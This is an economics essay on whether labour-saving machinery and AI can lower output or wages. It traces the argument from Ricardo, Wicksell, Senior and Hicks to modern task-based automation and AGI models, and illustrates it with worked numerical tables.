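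The critical elasticity rises with the machine's yield, from about 0.05 at a yield of 1.05 to about 0.71 at 1.5. At a yield of 2, output cannot fall however workers respond, because rents alone equal the country's entire former output. This meets Ricardo's condition that net produce become as large as gross produce had been, but the wage still falls to 0.5. In this example, a better machine makes a fall in output less likely but lowers wages further, because it competes more strongly for the land that workers need.

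The relevant elasticity measures how the amount people work responds to a lasting fall in pay, and even its sign is uncertain. A lower wage gives workers a reason to work less, because they lose less pay for each hour they take off, but also a reason to work more, because they are poorer. If the second effect is stronger, workers respond to the machine by working more, and output rises by more than Wicksell calculated. Landowners are richer, however, and those who also have jobs may work less.

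In an unpublished paper of 1890, as Acypreste and Mollo describe it, Wicksell listed several ways displaced workers might find jobs again. In one, workers accept lower pay and shorter hours, which opens up jobs for others. He counted this as a remedy for unemployment, and it may be one, but it spreads the work among more people without restoring the total amount of work.

### When a fall in output is not waste

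Samuelson argued that Wicksell's mistake came from misunderstanding what *Pareto optimality* implies. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Under ideal conditions competitive markets produce such outcomes, because people keep trading until no exchange would benefit both sides. Wicksell thought this meant a profitable invention could not lower total output. But total output can fall even when the outcome is Pareto optimal, because output doesn't include the time that people keep for themselves.

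In the land example with an elasticity of 1, about 17 workers stop working and output falls by 10.6. Owners gain 20 and total wages fall by 30.6. But the people who left were willing to work for 1 and not for 0.83, so each of them values the free time at something between the two. In total, that time is worth about 15.3 to them. Workers as a group therefore lose 15.3 rather than 30.6, and owners could compensate them fully and still be 4.7 ahead. Although output has fallen, nobody has passed up a worthwhile exchange. Forcing the 17 back to work would raise measured output but make the country worse off, at least by its own people's valuation.

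Owners could compensate workers, but they may not. Wicksell wrote that competition can maximise production while cutting the income of one class, and that it is a serious error to think competition therefore satisfies everyone's needs as well as possible. Acypreste and Mollo report that he rejected a minimum wage because it could cause permanent unemployment, and preferred to let wages fall and pay workers a subsidy. Humphrey similarly concludes that innovation can benefit everyone if profit-sharing accompanies it.

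The land example shows why he thought the choice of remedy mattered so much. A legal minimum wage of 1 would shift every acre to machines and leave no jobs. A subsidy of 0.17 for each person in work would restore everyone's pay to 1, and 100 people would go on working. It would cost 16.7, which a tax on land could raise out of the owners' gain of 20, and output would be 203.3. The effects would be less extreme in real economies, because few machines can run entirely without labour. The example still illustrates a useful principle, which is that a subsidy tied to work keeps up the supply of labour and therefore output, whereas a payment that people receive whether or not they work lets both fall.

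The harm from a fall in output also depends on what the displaced workers do instead. If they have chosen more leisure at a lower wage, the calculation above applies, and the loss is smaller than the fall in measured output. Some may be looking after children or repairing their own houses, which is useful work that the national accounts mostly leave out.

Early retirement is a more doubtful case. Someone who stops working on a state pension compares the wage with free time plus a pension that other people pay for. He may give up a job that produced 0.83 for time that is worth only 0.5 to him. The difference is wasted because taxes and benefits alter his choice. The theorem about competitive markets assumes that they don't distort choices in this way.

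Emigrants keep producing, but in another country. If all 100 workers in the example moved abroad and earned 1 each there, output at home would fall to 120, but the two countries' combined output would be 20 higher than before. According to Acypreste and Mollo, Wicksell recommended emigration to relieve hardship. He had a similar case in Sweden in mind. When timber became more valuable, landowners in districts such as Norrland and Småland found it profitable to plant trees on their fields, although a forest supports far fewer people than even the poorest farm. Wicksell called the resulting fall in wages a grievous wrong, but expected national output to rise as the displaced people moved to better farming districts. If they moved to America instead, Swedish output could well fall, and those who left might be better off than those who stayed.

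Ricardo's theory implies a smaller population, which is by far the worst of these outcomes if it results from hunger. Even then, it can be Pareto optimal, because once the workers have died, the landowners share the output of 120 and no survivor can gain except at another's expense. A gradual fall in births would be different, since no one need go hungry and income per person might even rise. The same drop in output, from 200 to 120, can result from famine, a wave of emigration or a country's decision to work less.

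### Ricardo's horses

Ricardo came close to the land example when he described a farmer who replaces fifty of his hundred men with horses. Unlike Ricardo's £7,500 machine, the horses eat food every year that would otherwise have fed workers, so they do harm even without a building period or a shortage of funds.

Total output can rise in this case, as Ricardo thought, but only if it includes the fodder. Suppose the hundred men harvest 120 units of food and eat 100, so the farmer keeps 20. With fifty men and some horses, he harvests 130. The men eat 50, the horses eat 50, and he keeps 30. Both the harvest and his income have grown. But modern statisticians treat fodder as an input, like fuel, and subtract it. By their measure, output falls from 120 to 80, the sum of the men's wages (50) and the farmer's income (30).

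On this measure, output falls unless the harvest reaches 170, enough to cover the old 120 plus everything the horses eat. This is because food that goes to workers counts as income, while food that goes to horses counts as a cost. A farmer who replaces men with horses therefore turns part of the country's income into a production cost, and he will do so whenever his own share grows.

Wicksell's objection applies here too, because the fifty men could offer to work for less than a horse costs to feed. But if they already earn only what they eat, they cannot do this for long without poor relief or some other support. Ricardo also saw that the dismissed men could find work in manufactures or as servants, fed from the farmer's larger surplus, if using horses raised the land's output enough. In the example, the surplus grows by 10, enough to support ten of the fifty.

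The economist Nassau Senior was more hopeful. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), he argued that replacing men with horses and cattle always turns out well in the end, although it usually causes distress at first, because the remaining workers produce more with the animals' help and the displaced workers can produce something else. Both effects exist, but they don't show that the change always turns out well. Displaced workers can produce something else only if they have food to live on and land or materials to work with, and the animals now use some of the food and the land that grows it.

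## The years in which machines are built instead of consumer goods

Senior thought machinery could lower the general level of wages in only two cases. One is Ricardo's case of horses that eat food workers would have eaten. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, he supposed that five horses eat as much as eight men and do the work of ten. A farmer who uses them can keep eight servants rather than six, but his land feeds 18 workers instead of 26. Senior believed this was happening in Ireland as he wrote.

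In the other case, people build a machine instead of producing goods for workers. Ricardo's £20,000 example works this way, and Senior restated it with workers in place of pounds. An employer starts each year with enough to pay 26 people. Twenty of them produce the next year's wages for all 26, and six make things for the employer's own use. One year he has ten of the twenty build a machine. With seven people to run and repair it, the machine will produce wages for 13 each year. The other ten produce wages for 13 while it is being built. The next year he can pay seven people to run the machine and six to make things for him as before, so he has lost nothing, but the fund for paying workers has halved.

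Senior concluded that the harm comes from the cost of building the machine, and that the machine's productive power has to make up for it. If the machine produced wages for 30, workers would end up better off. But even then they would have to live on wages for 13 in the year after it was built, which Senior did not discuss.

Senior also pointed out that workers need not go short if the employer gives up some of his own comforts. Five of the employer's six personal workers could build the machine in two years without ever shrinking the wage fund. Senior thought that owners paid for much of their machinery in this way, out of profits or rent. He did not believe that machines had ever reduced a country's annual produce, and as evidence he cited the output of cotton cloth for the home market, which rose from 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28. This evidence is weaker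 than he thought, because a country's total output also depends on what the machine builders would otherwise have made.

### Hicks's model of the transition

The British economist John Hicks worked out the timing in *Capital and Time* (1973). He called the path from one technique to another a *traverse*. Bidard's *The Hicksian Traverse* (2024) sets out the model in equations. Every project, whether a spinning mill or a data centre, has a construction phase, when the owner pays workers but has nothing to sell, and then a phase of use.

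Hicks distinguished between what an investment costs and how much productive capacity it adds. The distinction doesn't matter in a steady economy, because the same spending replaces the same capacity every year. But if a new kind of machine costs more to build, the same spending adds less capacity than is lost as old machines wear out.

This example follows Hicks's structure, but the numbers are only illustrative. Ten workers can build one machine of the old type in a year. The machine lasts four years and, with six workers running it, produces 10 units of consumer goods a year. Each worker earns one unit a year. Owners have ten machines built each year, so 40 are in use, with 240 people running them and 100 building replacements. Annual output is 400 units, of which workers receive 340 and owners consume the remaining 60.

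Someone then invents a machine that takes 15 workers to build but only three to run, and that produces as much and lasts as long as the old one. It returns about 31% a year on its cost, compared with 22% for the old one, so owners build only the new kind from then on. They keep the old machines running until they wear out. Hicks assumed that the wage is fixed and that owners put into new projects everything left after they pay the workers running the machines and cover their own usual consumption. The table's total output includes machines, valued at the wages paid to build them minus a quarter of that for each year of use.

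| Year | Old machines in use | New machines in use | Consumer goods | Workers employed | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 400 | 340 | 400 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7 | 367 | 307 | 373 |
| 3 | 20 | 13.8 | 338 | 278 | 353 |
| 4 | 10 | 21.5 | 315 | 255 | 340 |
| 5 | 0 | 30.3 | 303 | 243 | 341 |
| 6 | 0 | 33.7 | 337 | 277 | 387 |
| 7 | 0 | 38.3 | 383 | 323 | 448 |
| 8 | 0 | 44.5 | 445 | 385 | 529 |

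In year 1 owners spend 100 on construction as usual, but this buys only 6.7 machines, while 10 wear out. With fewer machines in use the next year, there are fewer goods to pay workers with. The decline continues until year 5, when employment is 29% below its starting level. Total output falls less than consumer goods output because owners are building up a stock of more expensive machines. Their income, counting this stock, rises from 60 to 98 by year 5. For several years net produce rises while gross produce falls, the combination Ricardo described.

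The recovery comes from higher profits. After wages, a new machine yields 7 units a year, compared with 4 for an old one. As new machines replace old ones, owners can spend more on construction, and by year 5 they have enough to build slightly more than ten machines a year. By year 8, output and employment are above their starting levels. Once everyone has a job, further growth would push up wages.

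This recovery requires owners to reinvest their gains. If they kept spending 100 a year on construction and consumed the rest, their consumption would rise to 87, but output would settle at 267 and employment at 180, so the fall in both would be permanent. Kraus and Wirth (2000), in *Savings, Expectations and Technological Unemployment*, tried several saving rules in Hicks's fixed-wage model and found that lasting unemployment was possible under all but one. They also found that it depends on investors' expectations. Cautious investors who expect demand to stay low invest too little to re-employ everyone.

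Flexible wages would make the dip shorter. If pay fell enough to keep all 340 people at work, they would build more machines, and the supply of consumer goods would fall to a low of 360 in year 3 and pass 400 in year 5. The wage would fall by about 12% at most. If we value machines at the original wage, total output would not fall, because the people who stopped making consumer goods would be making machines. Total output falls during the building period only if some people also stop working.

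Bidard examines this full-employment version and finds that it works only under restrictive conditions. Each project has to need less labour as it gets older. If a machine took more people to run than to build, the machines started in one year could need more workers the next year than the country had, and owners would have to abandon some of them. The machines in the table meet this condition easily, but Bidard sees little economic reason to expect it in general.

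Hicks's result also depends on the kind of invention. In the example, a new machine that cost no more to build than the old one would cause no dip, however much labour it saved. Hicks thought that Ricardo, although he wrote of "improved machinery", must have meant the *introduction* of machinery, where a method with a lot of fixed capital replaces one with hardly any. That describes the early factories better than the replacement of one generation of machines by the next.

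### Whether the wage fund limits employment

Samuelson defended Ricardo's conclusion in the 1980s but later rejected this way of reaching it. In *La Falacia Clásica Clásica*, the Spanish translation of an article on what he called the "classical classical fallacy", Samuelson (1994) attacked the belief that fixed capital is bad for wages and circulating capital is good for them. In his example, 100 acres support 100 workers at a subsistence wage, using only circulating capital. A machine then raises rent from 100 to 200 and reduces the population to 50. Next, a method without machines raises rent to 217 and reduces the population to 33. Finally, another machine raises rent to 333 and the population to 200. Landowners adopt each method because it pays more rent, and whether it uses a machine does not determine what happens to workers.

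He also denied that the wage fund determines wages. The wages employers advance are only part of what they spend on inputs, and people other than workers can eat the same food. How much of that spending and food goes to workers therefore depends on the market wage. On this view, the fund results from wages and employment, and economists who use it to explain them reverse cause and effect.

Samuelson objected that Hicks had the order of wage changes backwards. If the new machines take more labour to build, their introduction should start with an investment boom. Workers leave the cornfields to build them, each remaining farm worker becomes more valuable, and the wage rises. It may fall later, when the machines are in place and owners need only replace them.

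Both outcomes are possible in the example above. Suppose owners insist on building ten machines a year, even though each now costs 15. They have to cut their own consumption from 60 to 10 in the first year and to 40 in the second, while the output of consumer goods stays at 400. Employers want 390 workers in year 1, which would raise wages if only 340 were available. But at the old wage, the number of workers they want then falls by 30 a year, to 270 from year 5 onward. In Samuelson's boom, then, owners are the first to consume less. Hicks instead assumes that owners protect their consumption, so workers go short while the machines are being built.

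Amendola and Gaffard (2009), in *Revisiting the 'machinery effect'*, reply that Samuelson misread the classical economists' wage fund as the working part of an existing stock of physical capital, alongside the buildings and machines. They understand it as *free capital*, meaning all the resources owners have at the start of production, before committing them to anything. They cite the economist William Stanley Jevons, who objected to calling a railway fixed capital and preferred to think of capital as fixed in the railway. Once capital is fixed there, it cannot be used to pay anyone else until the railway earns something.

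This is a fair account of why timing matters, but it does not answer Samuelson's point that the fund has no fixed size. In the example, workers can receive at most 400 in year 1, because only 400 is available to consume. How much of it they receive depends on the owners. A closed economy without stocks can't consume goods it hasn't yet made, so some form of the constraint survives, but it limits workers and owners together. Rebeyrol's *Machinisme et lois du marché chez D. Ricardo* (1986) goes further and argues that Ricardo's result comes from rejecting the wage-fund theory.

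Amendola and Gaffard quote Hicks's list of ways to ease the constraint. A country can borrow from abroad, draw on stocks of finished goods, or temporarily consume less out of profits or wages. Importing food while people built machines would have spared Ricardo's workers most of their distress, if foreigners had been willing to wait for payment.

Amendola and Gaffard also describe a cause of the dip that does not depend on how much the new machines cost. A better technique raises the rate of interest, because investors can now earn more. Half-built projects that use the old technique may then be worth less than the cost of finishing them, so owners abandon them. Output falls later, when these projects would have come into use. Amendola and Gaffard take this mechanism from Patriarca (2009) and conclude that it is a coordination problem, which policy can ease.

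### How long the lost £7,500 takes to rebuild

Ricardo expected the harm to pass. He pointed out that the loss happens once but owners save every year, so he thought their savings "must soon" exceed the gross revenue the country lost to the machine. Cheaper goods would help, since owners could live as well as before on less and save the difference.

Ricardo's figures give some idea of how soon the owner could make up the £7,500 shortfall in the wage fund by saving from his profit of £2,000 a year. The last column assumes that he also saves the 10% he earns on the new capital.

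| Saved each year | Share of the £2,000 profit | Years to rebuild the fund | Years if he also saves the new profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | All | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| £1,000 | Half | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| £500 | A quarter | 15 | 9.6 |
| £200 | A tenth | 37.5 | 16.3 |

The wage fund would recover "soon" only if owners saved a large part of their income. If they saved £500 a year, many of the workers who lost their jobs would never see the recovery. Workers would lose about £60,000 in wages before the fund recovered, more than four and a half times their former annual wages.

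These times are also optimistic, because they assume that the owner puts all his savings into wages. If the rehired workers needed tools in the old proportion, £7 for every £13 of wages, he would have to save about £11,500, and the times in the third column would be about 50% longer. He might also prefer to spend his savings on more machines. Ricardo expected that as a country grew, food and therefore labour would become more expensive, and that owners would put a growing share of their savings into machinery.

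Ricardo thought that employers often cannot use a machine profitably until wages rise, and that this was why they were less tempted to use machinery in America, where food was cheap. If high wages lead to mechanisation, it happens when workers are already in demand. The economist Walter Eltis concluded that mechanisation of this kind cannot put employment on a downward trend, and that only sudden inventions can reduce the demand for labour. Amendola and Gaffard object that this confuses steady growth with a period of transition.

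All of this assumes that the owner built the machine out of the wage fund. Ricardo conceded that real inventions come gradually and that owners mostly pay for machines with new savings, which leaves no lost fund to rebuild. Workers still lose compared with a world in which owners saved just as much and spent it on wages, but Ricardo doubted that owners would do this. He thought that if they could not invest in machinery at home, they would invest abroad, whereas even a highly mechanised business at home needs some people to make and run its machines.

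### What happened in the United States when technology improved

*Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (Basu, Fernald and Kimball, 2004) tests whether better technology raises or lowers economic activity in the short run. It uses data from 1949 to 1996 on 29 industries that cover the private American economy outside farming and mining.

Technology is hard to measure. Economists often use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. But TFP rises in booms even when technology does not improve, because firms work their people and machines harder, and statisticians do not record the extra effort as an input. Basu and colleagues used hours per worker to correct for this, reasoning that a firm that needs more work will lengthen hours and demand more effort at the same time. They also allowed for economies of scale and for differences between industries.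 They took the remaining unexplained growth in output as their measure of technology, and its variance was only 55% of that of ordinary TFP.

Basu and colleagues found that when technology improved, total hours and business investment fell sharply within the year, while output hardly changed. Over the following two years, hours and investment recovered and output rose strongly, ending up about 1.5% higher for each 1% improvement in technology. Some economists who identify technology from its long-run effect on labour productivity have found that hours rise at once, but Basu and colleagues report that most studies agree with them that hours fall at first.

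The delay before output rises and the early fall in hours both look like Hicks's construction phase, but the rest of the pattern fits badly. In the numerical example, spending on construction rises every year after the first while employment falls, because the new machines are expensive and profitable. In the American data, business investment fell. Purchases of houses and durable goods rose immediately and other consumption rose slightly, though consumption should have fallen if people had been building machines instead of making consumer goods. The test is not ideal for Hicks's model, however, because it dates an improvement from when productivity rises, and much of the building may be over by then.

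Basu and colleagues prefer an explanation based on *sticky prices*, which firms change only occasionally. If neither prices nor the amount of money people spend changes in the short run, firms sell the same quantity as before. Better technology lets them produce it with fewer people and less equipment, so they cut hours and postpone investment. Later they lower their prices, sales grow, and hours and investment recover. The central bank could prevent the slump by cutting interest rates quickly enough, but it takes time to notice that technology has improved. Lower interest rates would be much less useful against a shortage of consumer goods in Hicks's construction phase, because they would encourage still more building.

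A study of Italian firms directly supports the sticky-price explanation. Marchetti and Nucci (2004), as described by Basu and colleagues, applied the same method to individual firms and also knew how often each firm changed its prices. Only the firms with rigid prices used less labour and other inputs when their technology improved. A shortage of resources during construction would not obviously cause this difference between firms.

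Basu and colleagues also considered whether the cost of moving workers and capital between industries could explain the slump. They measured how unevenly technology improved across industries each year, but adding this measure explained only slightly more of the variation in output and hours.

A later study, *Sector-Specific Technical Change* (Basu, Fernald and colleagues, 2013), comes closer to Hicks's question by separating improvements in making equipment from improvements in making consumer goods. It found that better technology for making investment goods sharply lowered hours, consumption and total output at first, while better technology for making consumer goods generally raised them. But investment also fell, whereas a phase of building machines should have raised it, and the results again mostly fit models with sticky prices.

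## Automation in task-based models: when output rises and wages fall

In Hicks's example, workers lose because building the new machines takes so much labour. Wages can also fall without any new machines being built, if existing equipment becomes able to do work that only people could do before. Economists now mostly study this with *task-based models*, in which output comes from many tasks and firms give each task to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the example of a business that makes shirts, which has to spin yarn, weave cloth, keep accounts and find customers. A power loom takes over the weaving rather than making workers better at all of these tasks.

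Acemoglu and Restrepo build on a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. A simplified version can be written in a few lines of algebra.

### One more task for the machines

Suppose that output comes from many equally important tasks. Capital does a share *a* of them and labour does the rest. The country has *K* units of capital and *L* workers, all of them employed. We measure capital so that one unit does as much of an automated task as one worker could. Firms spread the capital evenly over its tasks and the workers evenly over theirs, and output *Y* is given by

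ln *Y* = *a* × ln(*K*/*a*) + (1 − *a*) × ln(*L*/(1 − *a*))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a small change in the logarithm of a quantity is roughly the quantity's percentage change. Under competition, capital receives the share *a* of output and labour receives 1 − *a*. The rental price of a unit of capital is therefore *R* = *aY*/*K*, and the wage is *w* = (1 − *a*)*Y*/*L*.

Now let capital become able to do slightly more tasks, so that *a* rises a little. Differentiating the formula gives

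change in ln *Y* per unit of *a* = ln(*K*/*a*) − ln(*L*/(1 − *a*)) = ln(*w*/*R*)

The last step holds because firms spend the same amount, *Y*, on every task, so each automated task uses *Y*/*R* units of capital and each of the others uses *Y*/*w* workers. If capital costs a third as much as labour, the same spending buys three times as much of a task when it is automated.

The result is positive exactly when *w* is greater than *R*, which is also when a firm would want to automate the task. So in a competitive economy with fixed amounts of capital and labour, automation that firms choose to adopt cannot lower total output. Wicksell reached the same conclusion, and it has the same weakness here, since output could still fall if lower pay led some people to stop working. Ricardo's result does not arise, because the capital already exists and firms can move it freely between tasks.

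The effect on wages is different. The wage depends on output and on labour's share of it, and the share shrinks as *a* rises:

change in ln *w* per unit of *a* = ln(*w*/*R*) − 1/(1 − *a*)

The first term is the *productivity effect*. Automation makes the task cheaper, so output grows, which raises the demand for labour in all the other tasks. The second is the *displacement effect*. Workers who used to do the automated task move into the remaining tasks, where each additional worker adds less value.

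If capital does 40% of tasks, the displacement term is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The wage rises only if ln(*w*/*R*) exceeds this, that is, if labour costs more than about 5.3 times as much as capital for the same task. A machine that cut the cost of a task by three-quarters would therefore raise output but lower wages. The condition gets harder to meet as automation proceeds. If capital did 60% of tasks, labour would have to cost more than 12 times as much as capital.

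The table shows an economy with 100 workers and 200 units of capital, in which labour at first costs three times as much as capital. The share of tasks that are automated then rises from 40% to 50%. The last three columns differ only in how much capital the economy has after that rise.

| | Before | After, same capital | After, capital up 20% | After, capital up 87% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
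| Total output | 259 | 283 | 310 | 387 |
| Wage | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.93 |
| Rental price of capital | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Wage bill | 155 | 141 | 155 | 193 |
| Owners' income | 103 | 141 | 155 | 193 |
| Labour share | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the same capital as before, output rises by 9% and the wage falls by 9%. Owners gain 38 and workers lose 14. This resembles Ricardo's example of the horses rather than his £20,000 example, in which output halves.

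### How fast capital can grow

In the second column, the rental price of capital rises from 0.52 to 0.71 because the same 200 units now have more tasks to do. The higher return gives owners a reason to invest. If they keep adding capital until its rental price falls back to 0.52, the effect on wages changes completely.

Competition keeps the price of the product equal to the cost of making it. With output as the unit of account, this means that

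*a* × ln *R* + (1 − *a*) × ln *w* = 0

If *R* stays constant, then ln *w* = −ln *R* × *a*/(1 − *a*), and differentiating gives

change in ln *w* per unit of *a* = ln(*w*/*R*)/(1 − *a*)

The effect on wages is positive for any automation that firms want to adopt. Automating a task lowers costs. Competition prevents firms from keeping the saving, and owners of capital earn the same rental as before, so all of it goes to workers. Acemoglu and Johnson state a similar condition when they explain why economists expect wages to follow productivity. The two rise together if production has constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output) and the cost of capital does not increase with the demand for it.

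So even in this favourable case the labour share falls, from 60% to 50% in the table, but the wage is a quarter higher than before automation. Capital has to grow by 87% to raise the wage that much, but by only 20% to return it to its original level.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, prove that these two cases set the limits for wages and output in their model, however households weigh consumption now against consumption later when deciding how much to save. Wages and output are at least as high as if capital never grew, and at most as high as if it grew instantly until its return was back to normal. Where wages lie between these limits depends on what Korinek and Suh call a race between automation and capital accumulation.

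In their numerical example, capital can grow at 18% a year in the long run once machines do nearly everything. Wages then rise fastest if firms automate 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18% a year wages fall to a low level and stay there. Between 9% and 18%, wages grow more slowly than output, so the labour share must tend towards zero (the proposition in the 2024 paper gives the limit as one, which seems to be a slip). These rates depend on very productive capital. The rich countries of the past century are closer to the "business-as-usual" case, in which firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks a year and wages grow at about 2%.

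Several things could slow the accumulation of capital. Korinek and Suh point out that computing equipment may earn very high returns for a long time before there is enough of it, and until then it behaves differently from other capital. They also consider inputs that nobody can produce, such as certain minerals. If these inputs receive 10% of income, wages in their business-as-usual case peak after about ten years instead of rising forever, and lose their advantage over the return on capital after 25 years. This happens because the scarce inputs hold back investment while automation continues.

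### So-so automation and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term *so-so automation* for technology that is only just good enough for firms to adopt, so that it displaces workers without saving much. They argue that this kind of technology threatens workers, rather than "brilliant" automation. The table below uses the simple model to show why. It assumes that capital does 40% of tasks and gives the effect of raising that share by one percentage point.

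| Cost of labour relative to capital for the task | Change in output, capital fixed | Change in wage, capital fixed | Change in wage, rental price fixed | Growth in capital that keeps the wage steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | +0.1% | −1.6% | +0.2% | 3.9% |
| 2 times | +0.7% | −1.0% | +1.2% | 2.4% |
| 3 times | +1.1% | −0.6% | +1.8% | 1.4% |
| 5.3 times | +1.7% | 0 | +2.8% | 0 |
| 10 times | +2.3% | +0.6% | +3.8% | None needed |

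The first row shows so-so automation. Output barely changes, but the wage falls by 1.6%, nearly the full displacement effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this is most likely when the displaced workers were already low-paid. For example, replacing a low-paid cashier with a self-service checkout may save a shop very little, but the shop will still install it.

The harm from so-so automation also depends on how fast capital grows, as the fourth column shows. If the rental price of capital stays constant, wages barely change, and the only problem is that workers gain so little. But so-so automation also requires the most capital growth to keep wages steady, because it hardly raises productivity.

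If automation were the only kind of technical progress, labour's share of income would have shrunk long ago. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute its long stability to the creation of *new tasks* in which people have an advantage. When machines took over farm work and spinning in the nineteenth century, new jobs appeared for machinists, engineers, repairmen, conductors and managers. Computers replaced some clerical work but created jobs in programming, database design and computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of the growth in American employment between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks changed.

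In the simple model, a new task for workers replaces an old task done by capital, so *a* falls. This reverses the displacement effect and raises the wage by 1/(1 − *a*) per unit of tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the *reinstatement effect*. Firms adopt the new task only if it is worth more than the old one, so productivity also rises. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, *a* stays the same and workers receive their full share of the productivity gains from both automation and new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States, displacement was stronger over the three decades before 2019 than in the preceding decades, and reinstatement was considerably weaker.

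An earlier paper, *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), went further by letting firms choose whether to direct their research towards automation or new tasks. The number of new tasks then depends on which kind of research is more profitable, rather than on chance.

Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks are new. They divide work into much smaller pieces, each a basic function of the brain. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, understanding a student's question and noticing a confused expression. In their account, a new job such as "prompt engineering" (writing instructions for an AI model) combines old functions: deciding what result one wants, writing, reading and judging the output. If machines can already perform those functions, the new job will not necessarily go to a person.

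This objection does not apply to earlier machines such as looms and tractors, which could perform very few of those functions, so nearly any new job needed people for the rest. It matters more for AI, whose abilities are far broader. New products and services will presumably keep appearing, but they raise the demand for labour only if people can do some part of the work more cheaply than machines.

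### Whether a falling labour share has raised wages

The models above allow wages to rise or fall, which leaves open which side of the threshold real economies are on. Autor and Kausik (2026) give an optimistic answer in *Resolving the automation paradox*. Since the wage equals the labour share times output per hour, a technology that lowers the share by 1% still raises the wage if it raises output per hour by more than 1%. They prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker. More automation raises wages when the actual share is above that level and lowers them when it is below.

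The simple model illustrates this theorem. With two units of capital per worker, wages are highest when labour's share is about 68%, so further automation lowers wages in an economy where the share has already fallen to 60%, as in the first table. With six units, wages are highest at a labour share of about 53%. Raising the share of tasks automated from 40% to 50% then increases wages by nearly 2%, even if capital does not grow.

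Autor and Kausik applied a standard formula for output to data from the United States for 1954–2019 and from Japan and ten European countries from 1995 onwards. They estimate that a lower labour share would have raised wages in all twelve countries. In the United States, a 1% fall in the share would raise the average wage by 2.4%. The American share fell by about 0.1% a year, and they calculate that this accounted for about 16% of the growth in real wages. Most of the rest came from higher total factor productivity and more capital per worker. In the other countries the labour share rose slightly, which by their estimate held wage growth back by about 6%.

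The theorem is sound, but the estimates depend on a questionable choice of units. In the simple model, the amount of capital per worker has a definite meaning because one unit of capital does as much of a task as one worker. Autor and Kausik measure capital in dollars (or euros) and labour in hours, and put the ratio of the two directly into the formula. This treats a dollar's worth of equipment, used for a year, as equivalent to an hour of work, so equipment worth $2,000 could replace a full-time employee. Their American result implies a ratio of around 200. If they had counted labour in minutes, the ratio would have been about 3 and, with their other coefficients unchanged, a 1% fall in the labour share would *lower* the wage by about 0.3%.

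Their margins of error are narrow but cover only the uncertainty in one coefficient, not this choice. The 16% figure has the same weakness, because it comes from multiplying the fall in the labour share by the estimated effect. Real wages and the American labour share moved in opposite directions for decades, but it is still unclear whether the falling share caused part of the rise in pay.

Autor and Kausik assume that markets are competitive and that the labour share falls because of new technology or more capital. If it falls because firms have gained market power, or have taken over worker rents (the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere), they expect wages to fall too, since nothing has made production cheaper. Their result also describes a further step from the present position. A large enough drop in the labour share would take any economy past the point at which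 wages are highest.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion with a model that treats AI as a separate kind of capital. In this model, better AI raises wages unless it can replace labour very easily, and Yango puts the critical degree of substitution well above the usual estimates. But much of the evidence for this comes from robots and earlier kinds of automation, and AI may replace people more easily than those machines did.

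Output, the wage bill and the average wage can also all rise while some workers suffer large losses. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), people make AI, and it can replace some workers, such as customer service staff and routine coders. As AI becomes more productive, these workers' wages fall, because they can earn no more than the price of the AI that competes with them. The wages of engineers and others whose skills are needed to build AI grow faster than total output, and everyone else's wages keep pace with it. The model has no capital apart from the AI, so under competition all income is wages and the labour share stays at 100%.

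The losses in this model come from a shortage of engineers. Jackson and Kanik show that if the replaceable workers could build AI by themselves, all wages would rise in line with output. They also find that a monopolist who controlled AI would charge more for it, which would slow its adoption. The replaceable workers' wages would then fall less, but total output would be lower than under competition.

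### When machines can do every task

Ricardo considered the extreme case in letters he exchanged with McCulloch in June 1821, within weeks of publishing his new chapter. McCulloch tried to show that gross produce could not fall. He imagined a manufacturer whose workers make 100,000 yards of cotton, of which 10,000 are profit. The manufacturer replaces the workers with a machine that lasts for ever and makes only the 10,000 yards. McCulloch argued that the price of cotton would have to rise with so little on the market, yet Ricardo had agreed that no one would build a machine unless it made goods cheaper. McCulloch concluded that the case could never occur.

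Ricardo replied on 30 June that the price might rise a little, but only until high profits drew more capital into the trade. Meanwhile the workers would have lost their wages, so they would buy less corn and cloth, and the country would produce less cotton without producing more of anything else. He added that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, "there would be no demand for labour", and only capitalists who could buy or hire a machine could consume anything.

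Modern economists study this limit as *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. Like Ricardo, they conclude that the owners of machines would receive nearly all the income, but in their models the demand for labour would not disappear. As long as machines are scarce, an employer will pay a person to do a machine's job because that frees the machine to do something else.

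The simple model already shows this. Take 100 workers and 200 units of capital again, and let the share of tasks that capital can do rise from zero. At first the workers produce 100 by themselves and earn 1 each. The wage peaks at about 1.59 when capital does 32% of tasks, then falls. By the time capital does two-thirds of them, output has tripled to 300 but the wage is back to 1. A unit of capital also costs 1, so firms have no reason to automate further, even if machines become able to do every task.

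Korinek and Suh find the same rise and fall in wages in a more general model. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that a large amount of one task cannot easily make up for a lack of another. This makes the last human tasks very valuable and the final fall in wages very steep. In one example with ten units of capital per worker, wages climb with no sign of a coming fall until machines do about 80% of tasks. They start to fall shortly afterwards, and have lost about 85% of their value by the time machines do 91% of tasks.

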